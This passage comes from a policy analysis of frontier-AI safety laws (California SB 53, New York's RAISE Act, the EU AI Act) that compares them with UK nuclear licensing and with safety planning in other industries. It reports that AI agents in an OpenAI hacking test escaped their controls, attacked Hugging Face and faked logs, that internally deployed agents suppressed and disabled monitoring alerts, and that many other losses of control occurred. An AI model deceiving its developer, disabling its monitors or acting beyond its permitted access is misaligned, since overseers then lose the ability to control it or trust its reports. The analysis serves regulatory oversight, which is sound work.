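| Deception of the developer | The agents got around OpenAI's controls and faked logs | Whether the exception for evaluations applies, and whether catastrophic risk materially increased |

For the second row, a catastrophic risk has not materialised until there are mass casualties or enormous damage, because the definition is about a risk of harm on that scale. Someone could argue that a smaller harm of the same type is enough, since the models did exactly the sort of thing the definition describes, but this argument is weak.

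The fourth row is much closer. KQED reports that SB 53 expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion appears only in the fourth definition and covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", which means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, and KQED itself says nobody had told the models to escape. OpenAI could reply that breaking through barriers is a natural part of hacking, so any hacking test invites it. That reply is more convincing for the escape than for the faked logs.

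The requirement of materially increased catastrophic risk is harder to apply. The agents were trying to get test answers and did limited damage, and OpenAI had removed protections that its public products have. But hundreds of agents had worked together against another company for more than two days, and that company, rather than OpenAI, stopped them. A similar attack on a power grid or a payment system could plausibly have caused a billion dollars of damage. SB 53 does not specify how large the increase in risk must be or what to compare it with.

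It was probably reasonable for Cal OES to conclude in early August that the incident was not reportable, since METR and Redwood had not yet published their evidence of deception. That conclusion was much less obvious by September. The 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers a critical safety incident, so later evidence can create a duty to report that did not exist at first. But the developer makes the initial decision, and it does not have to explain to anyone why it chose not to report.

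Later events may fit the fourth definition better. In early October, OpenAI disclosed that agents it had deployed internally were able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). If this happened during ordinary work, the exception for evaluations would not apply. The public cannot find out whether OpenAI reported it to the state, because incident reports are exempt from California's public records law.

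State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told KQED after the intrusion that he still thought SB 53 was strong. By September he was telling Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the incident because it had several triggers for a report. SB 1047 would have given developers 72 hours to report an incident that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, for example because a model acted autonomously in a way no user had requested or technical controls failed critically. Neither example requires an injury or deception. Wiener is probably right, although OpenAI could have disputed whether the risk had demonstrably increased.

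The Hugging Face intrusion was one of several such incidents. Mission Local cites later disclosures that models from Anthropic and Meta had gained unauthorized access to outside systems, and a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. Mission Local found that SB 53 did not cover those incidents either. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

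New York's 72-hour deadline would have made little difference, since the state's definitions are the same. The EU Code would have been more useful because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. OpenAI has signed the Code, so it probably had five days to report the attack once it had connected the attack to its models. OpenAI could have argued that the breach was not serious enough to report, and the AI Office could not yet have fined the company, because the Office's enforcement powers began only on 2 August.

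Even some of SB 53's supporters, and the company at the centre of the case, now want California to do more. Ziosi and colleagues wrote in November that the state would need to make sure the government received enough information on serious incidents. In August, OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In September, Newsom ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026).

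### Who can order a developer to stop

An incident report is useful mainly if someone can act on it. In California, Cal OES must review the reports it receives but cannot order the developer to do anything. SB 53 gives no official the power to approve a model before release, delay its release, or halt its training or internal use. The Attorney General can seek a penalty after a violation.

New York's current law has no stop order either. A large developer must have a disclosure statement on file before operating in the state, which is a little like needing a licence, except that the office can't reject a statement because a model is dangerous. A missing or false statement carries a separate penalty of $1,000 a day. SB 1047 would have gone further by requiring developers to be able to shut their models down completely.

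General law fills some of this gap. SB 53 leaves other legal remedies in place, and a judge can order a company to change its conduct under California's Unfair Competition Law or public nuisance law. But the state must first persuade the judge, whereas an inspector with the power to issue stop orders could make a company stop the same day.

In the EU, providers don't need approval to release a model, but the Commission can intervene afterwards. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it may request that a provider reduce a risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about systemic risk. It may also request that the provider restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Commission can fine a provider that refuses. Before the Commission makes a request, the AI Office can hold a structured dialogue with the provider, and if the provider offers commitments, the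 Commission can make them binding.

These powers suit a model that people use through the provider's own servers, since the provider can switch it off. A recall does little once thousands of people have downloaded the weights. Withdrawal also wouldn't have ended the danger in July, because the agents were running inside OpenAI and one of the models was not on the market. A request to reduce the risk might have covered OpenAI's internal testing, but the Commission has yet to establish how far the Act lets it control what a company does with an unreleased model.

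ONR can intervene before, during and after an operation. It can withhold consent at a hold point, as in the earlier cooling pump example, and Condition 5 requires its consent for most consignments of nuclear material to places in the UK other than licensed sites. Condition 31 in ONR's handbook lets it order the shutdown of any operation already running and set the deadline. As with the power to halt a modification, ONR doesn't first have to show that the licensee broke a rule.

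The second paragraph of Condition 31 forbids the licensee to restart without ONR's consent. ONR needs a reason to direct the licensee to stop, but once it has given that direction, the licensee has to give ONR a reason to let it resume.

| | Approval before release or operation | Order to stop | Who decides when to resume |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | None | None | The developer |
| RAISE Act as amended | None, apart from filing a disclosure statement | None | The developer |
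| EU AI Act | None | The Commission can request restriction, withdrawal or recall, and fine a refusal | Depends on the Commission's measure |
| UK nuclear licence | Consent at hold points that ONR specifies | Condition 31, and halt powers in several others | ONR |

After the intrusion, OpenAI did much of what a regulator might have ordered, including a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models. But it decided for itself that two weeks was enough. With a power like Condition 31, a regulator could have asked to see the new monitoring before OpenAI resumed.

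A stop order can also be a mistake, so the case for emergency powers depends on who would hold them. Halting a large training run is expensive, and an official who did not understand the system might stop the wrong process or demand a fix that made things worse. Cal OES is a disaster-response agency, so if California copied Condition 31 and gave it this power, the agency would probably either not use it or use it badly.

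### What a violation costs

SB 53 sets penalties according to severity, up to $1 million per violation. New York allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the maximums in the original RAISE Act. Neither state's maximum rises with the size of the company. SB 53 does not define what counts as a single violation, so if a developer skipped the same promised test on five models, the Attorney General could argue for five penalties. In the EU, the maximum for a company with turnover above €500 million is 3% of its worldwide turnover in the previous financial year.

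OpenAI's revenue in 2025, the year that would count for an EU fine imposed in 2026, was roughly $13 billion. That is about $1.5 million an hour, so the maximum penalty for one violation in California equals around 40 minutes of revenue. New York's higher maximum equals about two hours. The EU's maximum is

$$0.03 \times \$13\text{ billion} = \$390\text{ million},$$

or about 11 days of revenue. OpenAI has presumably grown since, which would make the fixed state penalties even smaller by comparison.

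These sums matter most when a developer is tempted to break its own framework. If a company of this size skipped the last week of testing it had promised in its framework, it could release its new model a week earlier. Its revenue is about $250 million a week, so if the model raised that by 1%, the extra week would bring in about $2.5 million, more than twice California's maximum penalty for the violation. The gain would exceed the EU's maximum only if the model raised that week's revenue by more than 150%.

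The calculation uses revenue rather than profit and leaves out the chance that the developer is not caught. The EU would also rarely impose its maximum fine for one missed week. Bad publicity, lost customers and a prolonged investigation could cost a developer far more than any of these fines, but if it complies with California's law because of those losses, the state's penalty itself adds little deterrence. A nuclear licensee that breaks a licence condition commits a criminal offence, and a shutdown under Condition 31 can easily cost it more than a $1 million fine, since a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down.

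### Enforcement up to December 2026

California's main action against a frontier developer does not appear to rely on SB 53. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation of OpenAI in September 2026, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. According to Xinhua, the suit alleges violations of the Unfair Competition Law and seeks to end a public nuisance. The state wants court orders to change OpenAI's conduct, repayment of improperly obtained money, the surrender of related profits, and $2,500 from each defendant for every proven violation of that law.

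The amount is much smaller than SB 53's $1 million, though the total depends on how a court counts violations. The orders are probably more useful to the state, because SB 53 has no equivalent.

In *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Department of Justice accuses OpenAI of developing and testing models without the safeguards and monitoring "necessary to adequately protect the public." SB 53 doesn't let the Attorney General claim that a developer's safeguards are inadequate. Attorney General Bonta has in effect asked a judge to decide, under much older and more general laws, whether a frontier developer's precautions were good enough. If he wins, California's courts may create an adequacy test that its legislature left out, but it would come without technical guidance and only after an incident.

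The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing, and that it had publicly disclosed only 27. SB 53 would not have required OpenAI to report any of these incidents unless someone was injured or the models deceived the company in a sufficiently dangerous way.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told Boone that the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major AI lab had identified. He pointed to OpenAI's technical reports and stronger safeguards, and said the company would continue to work with the Attorney General. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

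Nobody appears to have brought a public case for a penalty under SB 53 by early December 2026. The Midas Project, which made the allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex in February, accused OpenAI of another violation in September. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports the group's claim that OpenAI released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control. If the promise is in OpenAI's legal framework, this is the type of violation SB 53 handles best, because a court would only need to compare what the company promised with what it published.

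New York cannot enforce its law until January 2027. In the EU, the requests for information sent since August do not appear to have led to a fine or a restriction on any general-purpose model.

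## What self-written safety plans have achieved in other industries

Other industries have had to write their own safety plans since about 1990, long enough for researchers to measure some of the results. Nobody can yet measure whether the AI framework laws make models safer, because even SB 53 has been in force for less than a year.

### Toxic chemicals

In the early 1990s, 14 American states required manufacturing plants to review their use of toxic chemicals, write plans for reducing it and file public progress reports. In *Are management-based regulations effective?*, Bennear (2007) compared plants in these states with plants in the others, using data on just over 31,000 plants from the Toxics Release Inventory. Large plants report their toxic releases to this federal register every year, whether or not their state has a planning law.

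Plants subject to planning laws cut their releases by 30% more than other plants, according to Stavins and Miller's final grant report, *Regulating Pollution Through Information Disclosure*. The analysis allowed for differences between plants and firms, other regulations, the environmental attitudes of each state's residents, and changes over time unrelated to the laws. This is probably the best evidence that a law can reduce harm by requiring firms to plan, without telling them how much to reduce it.

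The effect seems to have been temporary. The difference was clear for about six years after a state adopted its law and then faded. A likely reason is that a plant finds the cheap fixes, such as repairing a leaking valve or dropping a solvent it doesn't need, when it writes its first plan, and has fewer left to find when it writes later ones.

States may also have passed these laws because local companies were already becoming cleaner. In that case, some of the improvement attributed to the laws would have happened without them. Statistical controls reduce this problem but can't remove it.

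Another difficulty is that a plant has to report a chemical only if it uses more than a threshold amount. Suppose a plant releases 500 pounds each of two chemicals, and the next year it reports 495 pounds of the first and nothing for the second, because its use of the second has dipped just below the threshold. Its reported releases have roughly halved, but its actual releases may have fallen by only 5 pounds. Stavins and Miller report that such gaps could account for up to 40% of the apparent decline in Massachusetts. The thresholds applied in every state, so they would exaggerate the effect of planning only if plants with a planning duty fell below them more often than other plants did. That is plausible, since the plans were about using less of these chemicals.

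Bui and Kapon (2011), in *The Impact of Voluntary Programs on Polluting Behavior*, found a smaller effect, with releases falling by 11% to 15%. They followed nearly 6,500 plants that reported every year from 1988 to 2003, and used the different dates on which states started pollution-prevention programmes to estimate their effect. These programmes included technical advice, grants and awards, so the result does not isolate the effect of planning duties. Filing fees and penalties for not reporting changed the releases only of chemicals that regulators could easily monitor, which matters for any law that relies on reports.

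### Juice, chicken and seafood

Food safety plans follow a method called Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Points (HACCP). A cider maker, for example, would identify bacteria on fallen apples as a hazard and pasteurisation as the step that controls it. The maker would then set a minimum temperature and heating time, monitor both, decide in advance what to do with a batch that falls short, and keep records. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Hazard Analysis and Critical Control Point (HACCP)* (2001) made the method compulsory for fruit and vegetable juice after a series of food hazards linked to juice products.

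Minor and Parrett (2017) estimated that the juice rule prevented between 462 and 508 illnesses a year. They used national records of foodborne illness from 1998 to 2008 and a difference-in-differences method, which compares changes in a regulated group with those in an unregulated one over the same period. They found that the rule's benefits compared favourably with its estimated costs.

It is less clear that planning caused the improvement. The Mercatus Center's *Federal Regulation of Food Safety* argues that the solution was pasteurisation, not HACCP. The rule also sets an outcome standard, requiring processors to reduce the most resistant relevant germ by a factor of 100,000. A cider maker whose process killed only 99% of the bacteria would be breaking the rule, however good its written plan. The study therefore measured the combined effect of a plan and an outcome standard, and cannot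 separate the two.

The evidence on chicken has the same problem and comes from a weaker study design. Food Safety News' *FSIS final rule on pathogen reduction still making a difference* cites research by Williams and Ebel, who found that *Salmonella* contamination of broiler carcasses fell by 56% between 1995, before the US Department of Agriculture announced its HACCP rule, and 2000. This is a before-and-after comparison, so other changes in those years could have contributed. The department also tested for the bacteria to check that the plants' plans worked.

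*Was It Something I Ate?*, a study of the FDA's seafood programme, found that the threat of inspection significantly improved firms' compliance with sanitation standards but had no statistically significant effect on their compliance with HACCP, which requires firms to write and follow their own hazard-control plans. Firms presumably know that an inspector can spot a dirty floor more easily than a poor hazard analysis. Firms that complied with HACCP were also no better at sanitation, although the FDA had expected them to be.

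### Oil platforms after Piper Alpha

In July 1988, gas leaking from a pump on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, exploded and killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry led Britain to replace its detailed offshore rules with a duty to write a safety case. From 1992, the operator of each installation had to show that it had identified the major hazards and reduced the risks as low as reasonably practicable. Operating without a safety case accepted by the Health and Safety Executive (HSE) became an offence.

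HSE had accepted 225 safety cases for existing installations by November 1995 and refused none, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges*. But it accepted many of them only after the operators committed to major improvement programmes, sometimes following long discussions. A power to refuse can influence operators even if the regulator never uses it, as long as they believe that the regulator would.

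HSE's *An interim evaluation of the Offshore Installation (Safety Case) Regulations 1992* (1995) estimated that the average risk to an individual worker had fallen by about 70%, according to Oil & Gas Journal. The study came only three years after the regulations and based its estimate on a sample of the operators' own figures. Operators had an incentive to calculate a large improvement because they were trying to get their safety cases accepted.

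Leaks are better evidence because they can be counted. In *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp studied oil and gas leaks from British offshore installations, any of which could have caused another fire. After allowing for each installation's age, type, location and water depth, they found that leaks per installation fell by 3.2% a year between 1995 and 2011, or about 40% in total. Major leaks fell further, from about 19 a year in the late 1990s to about 4 by 2012.

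The authors credit the safety case regime and the companies' commitment to it, but their data are not enough to show this. The figures start after the regime began and include no country or group of platforms without it, so better technology might have produced the same trend. When they added the price of oil to their models, the downward trend was no longer statistically significant. It shrank to less than 1% a year in one model, and in the other it became steeper but too imprecise to rely on. It is fair to conclude that leaks became less common under the regime, but nobody has shown how much of the fall it caused.

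### The walruses in the Gulf of Mexico

On 20 April 2010, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and started the largest marine oil spill in American history. Federal law required BP, which owned most of the well, to have a response plan for spills in the Gulf of Mexico. BP's plan was nearly 600 pages long, but it listed walruses, sea otters and sea lions as local wildlife, although none of them lives in the Gulf, and one of the wildlife experts it named had died in 2005.

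A presidential commission reported in January 2011 that BP had copied half of the natural resources appendix in its Gulf oil spill response plan from government websites, apparently without checking whether the material applied to the Gulf. The same contractor, the Response Group, had prepared plans for BP, ExxonMobil, Chevron, ConocoPhillips and Shell. When a congressional committee compared the five plans in June 2010, its chairman described them as 90% identical. Three of the other four, like BP's, mentioned walruses, which do not live in the Gulf. Comparing BP's plan with its competitors' would therefore not have shown an official that anything was wrong.

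The most serious defect in BP's plan was its estimate of how much oil the company could clean up. BP stated that it could call on enough equipment to recover about 490,000 barrels a day. The government later estimated that the well released at most about 62,000 barrels a day, roughly an eighth of that amount, but skimming vessels collected only about 3% of the oil. BP also had no proven way to close a well that had blown out a mile under the sea, and it took 87 days to stop the flow.

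The Minerals Management Service (MMS), the federal agency that regulated offshore drilling, approved BP's plan in 2009, although it had the legal power to reject the plan. MMS rules let a company calculate how much oil it could recover in a day as 20% of its skimmers' daily pumping capacity, as rated by the manufacturers. Oil on the open sea spreads into thin, broken patches, so a skimmer pumping at its rated speed can collect mostly water. BP's figure could therefore follow the rules and still be badly wrong.

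The commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon oil spill found that the Minerals Management Service (MMS) lacked the resources to review oil companies' spill response plans critically and did not ask other federal agencies with relevant expertise to comment on them. Biologists at those agencies could have caught the plans' mention of walruses, which do not live in the Gulf of Mexico. MMS also collected the government's income from offshore drilling, which gave it a reason not to hold up drilling.

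BP had little reason to examine its plan more closely. It needed an approved plan to drill, and a thin plan got the same approval as a good one. There had been no comparable blowout in American waters for decades, so nobody had tried such a plan in a real emergency and found that it didn't work.

### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in mid-air. It exploded a few minutes later, killing all 14 people on board. The fire probably started when fuel reached an extremely hot air duct.

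The Nimrod's safety case, completed the year before, was supposed to identify dangers of this kind. Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who reviewed the accident for the government, called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his October 2009 report. He concluded that a careful one would have exposed the danger and saved the crew.

Three organisations worked on the Nimrod safety case. BAE Systems, the manufacturer, identified and analysed the hazards under contract. The Ministry of Defence team responsible for the aircraft managed the project and accepted the result. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser.

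BAE left about 40% of the hazards "open", meaning it had not finished dealing with them, and about 30% unclassified. According to Haddon-Cave, its representatives deliberately hid how much was unfinished from their customer at a meeting in 2004 and gave the impression that the work was complete. QinetiQ supported signing off the work without having properly read BAE's reports. The ministry's team had given the project to a relatively junior person with too little supervision. The team then worked through the remaining hazards itself and classified the risk of a fire around the hot duct as tolerable.

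Each organisation could reassure itself that another had done the checking. The ministry had hired the manufacturer because it knew the aircraft best, and had an independent adviser, QinetiQ, to check the manufacturer's work. But the ministry, which was QinetiQ's client, wanted the work finished. From the outside the system would have looked strong, because it had an expert author, an outside reviewer and a customer that could refuse the work.

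Haddon-Cave traced much of the failure to a shared belief that the aircraft was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. People who believe this will treat a safety case as paperwork because they think they already know its conclusion. But the dangerous duct had been there for most of those years. Fuel had rarely come into dangerous contact with it, so the aircraft's record did not show that the design was safe.

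### What made planning work

No experiment has directly compared good and bad laws requiring safety plans, so any list of conditions for success is partly a judgement. These cases suggest that such laws work better when someone can count the harm, a competent reviewer can reject the plan, and the firm gains from planning well.

| Plans | Could anyone count the results? | Who could reject a plan? | What did the author gain from a good plan? |
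|---|---|---|---|
| Juice safety | Yes, in germs and illnesses | FDA, through inspection | Fewer outbreaks and recalls |
| British offshore safety cases | Partly, in leaks | HSE, before operation | Permission to operate, and fewer fires |
| Gulf spill response | Hardly, because large spills were so rare | MMS, which lacked the resources for a critical review | Little more than from a bad plan |
| Nimrod safety case | Hardly, for the same reason | The Ministry of Defence, which relied on the author and an adviser | Little more than from a bad plan, unless an accident followed |

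The table omits the state laws on toxic chemicals, which apparently worked even though the states mostly let the plants decide what went into their plans. A plant that used less solvent kept the savings, and its neighbours could read its progress reports. If firms profit from reducing a harm and outsiders can measure it, a regulator probably doesn't need to study every plan.

Planning often achieves less where there is no profit in it. Coglianese and Nash, in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance*, discussed four studies, including an early version of Bennear's, and concluded that the effects ranged "from clearly positive to marginal to nonexistent". In another of the studies, about 300 metal-finishing firms joined a voluntary federal programme and reported cleaner operations, but they had made many of the improvements before the programme started.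 A third study was a survey of 3,200 manufacturing facilities. Those that had adopted a formal environmental management system because a customer required it reported fewer spills and better recycling and energy use, but no difference in other areas.

Coglianese and Nash report that several participants at a conference on the subject warned that firms without enough incentive may "simply go through the motions". Many also thought that the largest improvements need big investments, which a planning duty alone is unlikely to produce. For example, a plant might fix a leaking valve that its plan revealed, but a plan alone probably won't lead it to replace its whole production line.

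The failures also show that the power to reject a plan is not enough, since MMS and the Ministry of Defence both had it. HSE had specialist staff who argued with operators, and the operators promised improvements.

One theoretical objection to making measurable results a condition is that planning duties suit varied firms and risks that are hard to measure. Coglianese and Lazer take this view in *Management-Based Regulation*, and Bennear's model, which Stavins and Miller summarise, supports it. The objection is correct about which type of rule to choose, because officials can't enforce a limit on a risk they can't measure, and a planning duty may be the best option left. But the model also assumes that planning effort is easy to observe and reduces the risk. BP's 600 pages cast doubt on this, because a plan can look like a great deal of effort without reducing the risk.

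### How far the comparison reaches frontier AI

Frontier developers have commercial reasons to plan for theft and loss of control. A company whose model weights were stolen would lose its most valuable asset, and business customers don't want agents that ignore instructions. Developers gain much less from stopping a user from making a biological weapon. The victims would mostly be people outside the company, the safeguards annoy legitimate scientists, and testing delays releases. If the pattern from other industries holds, company frameworks will work best where safety is also profitable, though nobody appears to have tested this.

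Review is weaker in California and New York than in any of the cases in the table, because no official in either state can reject a framework for being inadequate. The EU's AI Office can challenge a framework, which puts it somewhere between HSE and MMS. Whether it becomes more like HSE or MMS will depend largely on its staff.

The comparison is weakest on measurement. Suppose that an industry with poor safety plans has a 1% chance of a catastrophe each year, and that good plans would halve it. The chances of getting through ten years without a catastrophe are

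$$0.99^{10} \approx 90\% \quad \text{with poor plans, and} \quad 0.995^{10} \approx 95\% \quad \text{with good ones.}$$

Ten years without a catastrophe would therefore provide almost no evidence about whether the plans were any good. An observer would need about 300 years without one, with unchanged technology, to be 95% confident that the yearly chance of one was below 1%.

The encouraging studies all concern frequent harms, because this kind of study needs many cases. They are poor evidence that planning works for rare disasters, though they don't show that it fails. Chemical accidents fall between the two in frequency. Coglianese and Nash describe an analysis by Paul Kleindorfer of nearly 2,000 accidents at more than 15,000 American facilities, enough to show that economic, regulatory and community factors all affect accident rates. Only a few companies develop frontier models, so even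 a moderately rare kind of accident would give researchers very few cases to analyse.

The offshore industry dealt with this by counting leaks instead of explosions. AI has possible equivalents, such as agents escaping from test environments, models disabling their monitors and users defeating safeguards. If the allegations in California's complaint against OpenAI are right, there have been many such incidents. But the count would also rise if a developer ran more agents or watched them more closely. Acheampong and colleagues could divide leaks by the number of installations. The natural equivalent for AI would be to divide incidents by the number of hours that agents had run, but the state laws do not require developers to publish that number. If developers had to report only incidents above some threshold, they could also stay just below it, as some Massachusetts plants did.

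A fall in such incidents would also be much harder to interpret. Engineers understand how a gas leak becomes an explosion, and a platform changes little from year to year. Nobody knows how many escapes from a test environment correspond to one catastrophe, and the answer could change with each new model. The Nimrod's 30 years of safe flying were misleading even though the aircraft changed only slowly.

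## What adding an adequacy duty would require

Since nobody can count the catastrophes that a good framework prevents, someone has to judge the framework itself. California could start by inserting the word "adequate" into SB 53. That would give the Attorney General a new argument against a thin framework, but a court would have little help in deciding what the word meant. To make the duty workable, a legislature would also have to provide:

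- an outcome that the framework has to achieve;
- a benchmark of good practice, so that developers and officials don't argue about every safeguard from scratch;
- reviewers outside the company who are competent to judge the framework;
- a power to reject it, or to freeze parts of it so that the developer cannot change them alone;
- money to pay for the reviewers.

British nuclear regulation has all five, but they come from different sources. The 1974 Act sets the outcome, the benchmark is mostly in ONR's guidance, and the power to approve and freeze is in the licence. ONR supplies the reviewers, and the industry pays for most of their work.

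A required outcome and specialist reviewers are much less useful separately. Without an outcome to apply, reviewers can only check whether a developer followed its own framework, which is the weakness of audits that test only compliance. If the law sets an outcome but provides no specialist reviewers, a court has to choose between opposing experts, as it would have under the duties that California and New York dropped.

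### A model clause

Condition 14 of the nuclear licence, on safety cases, is a good model because it is short and leaves the method to the licensee. An equivalent for AI might read as follows (the wording is invented):

Under the proposed adequacy duty, a large frontier developer must make and implement adequate arrangements for producing and reviewing a safety case for each frontier model. The safety case must show that catastrophic risk from the model is as low as reasonably practicable during training, internal use and release. The developer must submit for approval any part of these arrangements that the regulator specifies, and must not alter an approved part without the regulator's approval, except to strengthen it. It must also give the regulator any safety case, and the evidence behind it, on request. The regulator must publish guidance on good practice and take it into account in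 judging adequacy.

"Make and implement" adds little to SB 53, which already requires a developer to write and follow a framework. "Adequate" would cover the case of Birch, the invented developer that released an unprotected model because its own threshold was 60 points. Birch made and implemented its arrangements, but the regulator could find that the threshold was too high for them to be adequate.

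The required outcome is risk that is "as low as reasonably practicable". Condition 14 doesn't need these words because the general law on safety at work supplies them, but California has no similar regulatory duty for AI models. A legislature could instead write "no unreasonable risk", which American courts would find more familiar. Birch would probably fail either test, but the two differ when a risk is already fairly low. Under the American wording, a developer could probably stop once the remaining risk was reasonable, whereas the British wording would require another safeguard if it was cheap enough.

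The phrase "during training, internal use and release" matters partly because the Hugging Face intrusion began in an internal test. It also matters because a developer can filter dangerous biology out of its training data fairly cheaply before training starts, but may have to build the model again if it waits until afterwards. If the duty began at release, the developer could argue, perhaps correctly, that filtering was no longer reasonably practicable. ONR sets early hold points at nuclear sites for the same reason.

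The second paragraph lets a small regulator call in only the parts of a framework it considers most important. It might call in the thresholds for biological weapons and the security of model weights, but not the schedule of committee meetings. The parts it didn't call in would still have to be adequate.

The third paragraph would have prevented Alder from raising an approved threshold on Monday to release a model on Wednesday. Unlike the nuclear conditions, the clause would let a developer strengthen its safeguards without waiting for approval. A developer that wrongly treated a weaker rule as a stronger one would be in breach, so it would have a reason to ask first in doubtful cases, such as Anthropic's rewording of its weapons threshold.

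A regulator with access to the raw test results would not have to rely on the developer's summary of them. Published guidance would give a cautious developer some idea of what would pass and make it harder for an official to invent a new requirement the week before a release.

The clause would need supporting provisions, including a power to halt dangerous work, a right of appeal and penalties large enough to deter violations. It would also use SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk. An intrusion like the one in July would be evidence that a developer's containment was poor, but harm on that scale would not meet the definition.

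### California's report of November 2026

California has begun to consider several of these parts. In September 2026, Kuang reported, Newsom issued an executive order that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier. The order led to *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the state's Government Operations Agency published on 18 November. The outside experts who advised on it were Jason Goldman, a former White House digital officer, and the academics Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. The agency also consulted Cal OES.

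Its central recommendation, in the words of the Governor of California's summary, is that "the state, not companies themselves, should set baseline standards". This breaks with SB 53, under which companies write the only standards they must follow on catastrophic risk.

The result would be goal-setting regulation if the state's standards set outcomes, such as "keep the risk of theft as low as reasonably practicable", rather than prescribing measures, such as "encrypt model weights with 256-bit keys". The recommendation applies to all AI companies, but a measure that suits OpenAI may make no sense for a ten-person firm with a small model. The state would therefore probably have to write broad outcomes, set a very low minimum or vary the standards by risk.

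The report also recommends independent safety testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. Developers would have to write protocols for containing risks and shutting down their models, and have someone verify those protocols. This comes close to an adequacy test for one part of a framework, because a verifier could presumably fail a protocol that would not stop the model. The state could also order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.

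Finally, the state would gain the power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. A cap is prescriptive, and closer to a legal limit on radiation dose than to the duty to make adequate arrangements, because a developer that exceeded it could not use excellent safeguards as a defence.

These are recommendations, and the legislature would have to turn the main ones into law. In September, Newsom signed two supporting laws, SB 813, on organisations that verify the safety of AI systems, and AB 1405, on AI auditors. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) tells agencies to speed up work on both, and describes the verification organisations as reviewing models for safety risks and making recommendations. A developer can ignore a recommendation, so this is weaker than a power to reject its framework.

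The work on auditors could still supply a benchmark. A California State Assembly committee analysed a version of the scheme in which a state commission would write two sets of standards. Auditors would use the minimum set to check whether a system met California's legal requirements, and the advanced set to check whether it substantially exceeded them and reflected emerging best practice. The minimum set would add little on catastrophic risk, because California law sets no level of safety to test against. The advanced set would be much more useful if a law with an adequacy duty required regulators to consider it.

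### The ASSURE bill

On 7 December 2026, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, the AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act, which would amend SB 53. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *RTFB*, summarised it as SB 53 with embedded evaluators and "actual enforcement". He also noted that it would lower the computing threshold for a frontier model to 10²⁵ operations, the same as the EU's, and would treat recursive self-improvement as a catastrophic risk.

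The bill would define a large developer by spending instead of revenue. According to Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *The AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement (ASSURE) Act* (2026), the strongest duties would apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research and development. A young company with a powerful model would therefore no longer be exempt just because it had few customers.

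Developers would have to assess each frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally and before releasing it. They would have to report a critical safety incident within 24 hours, or within one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The definition of a critical safety incident would expand to include the past summer's losses of control. The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers. Cal OES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or require disclosure of information about it.

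SB 27, a second bill introduced the same day by State Senator Josh Becker, goes further. It would limit the share of computing power that developers may devote to AI research and development, and require minimum spending on safety and security. White reports in *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills* that developers would also publish monthly accounts of how they divide computing power between safety research and advancing their models, and that independent evaluators would check these accounts. Cal OES could restrict the deployment of frontier models.

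| Provision | Proposal | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline standards set by the state | November report | Goal-setting or prescriptive, depending on the wording |
| Verified shutdown protocols | November report | Goal-setting, if a verifier can fail a bad protocol |
| Risk assessment before internal use and release | AB 1 | Management-based |
| Incident reports within 24 hours or one hour | AB 1 | Prescriptive |
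| State-assigned embedded evaluators | AB 1 | A means of checking, which could serve any type of rule |
| Emergency orders | AB 1 | An enforcement power |
| Limits on computing power for AI research | SB 27 | Prescriptive |

AB 1 is strongest on reviewers, because state-assigned evaluators would depend less on the developer than auditors it had hired, and they would be present before anything went wrong. The bill is weaker on outcomes, because it would require developers to assess catastrophic risk but not to keep it below any level. Birch did assess its model. An embedded evaluator would have seen the 35-point gain and might have objected strongly, but the emergency orders that Bauer-Kahan describes are for dealing with critical safety incidents, and none had occurred before the release.

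Legislators could use the "substantive requirements" promised in the bill to add a required outcome. Adding the first sentence of New York's S 10456, which would require frameworks to meet minimum standards to prevent unreasonable risk, would probably do more to make frameworks adequate than shortening any of the reporting deadlines. The legislature's 2027 session starts in earnest on 4 January, and AB 1 could change a lot before it reaches the new governor, Xavier Becerra.

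### Arguments over the bills

Bauer-Kahan's main argument is that the public knows about the recent losses of control mostly because companies chose to disclose them. This is a good argument for better reporting, but it doesn't by itself show that the state should judge frameworks. Officials could learn about every incident and still have no power over the rules that allowed it.

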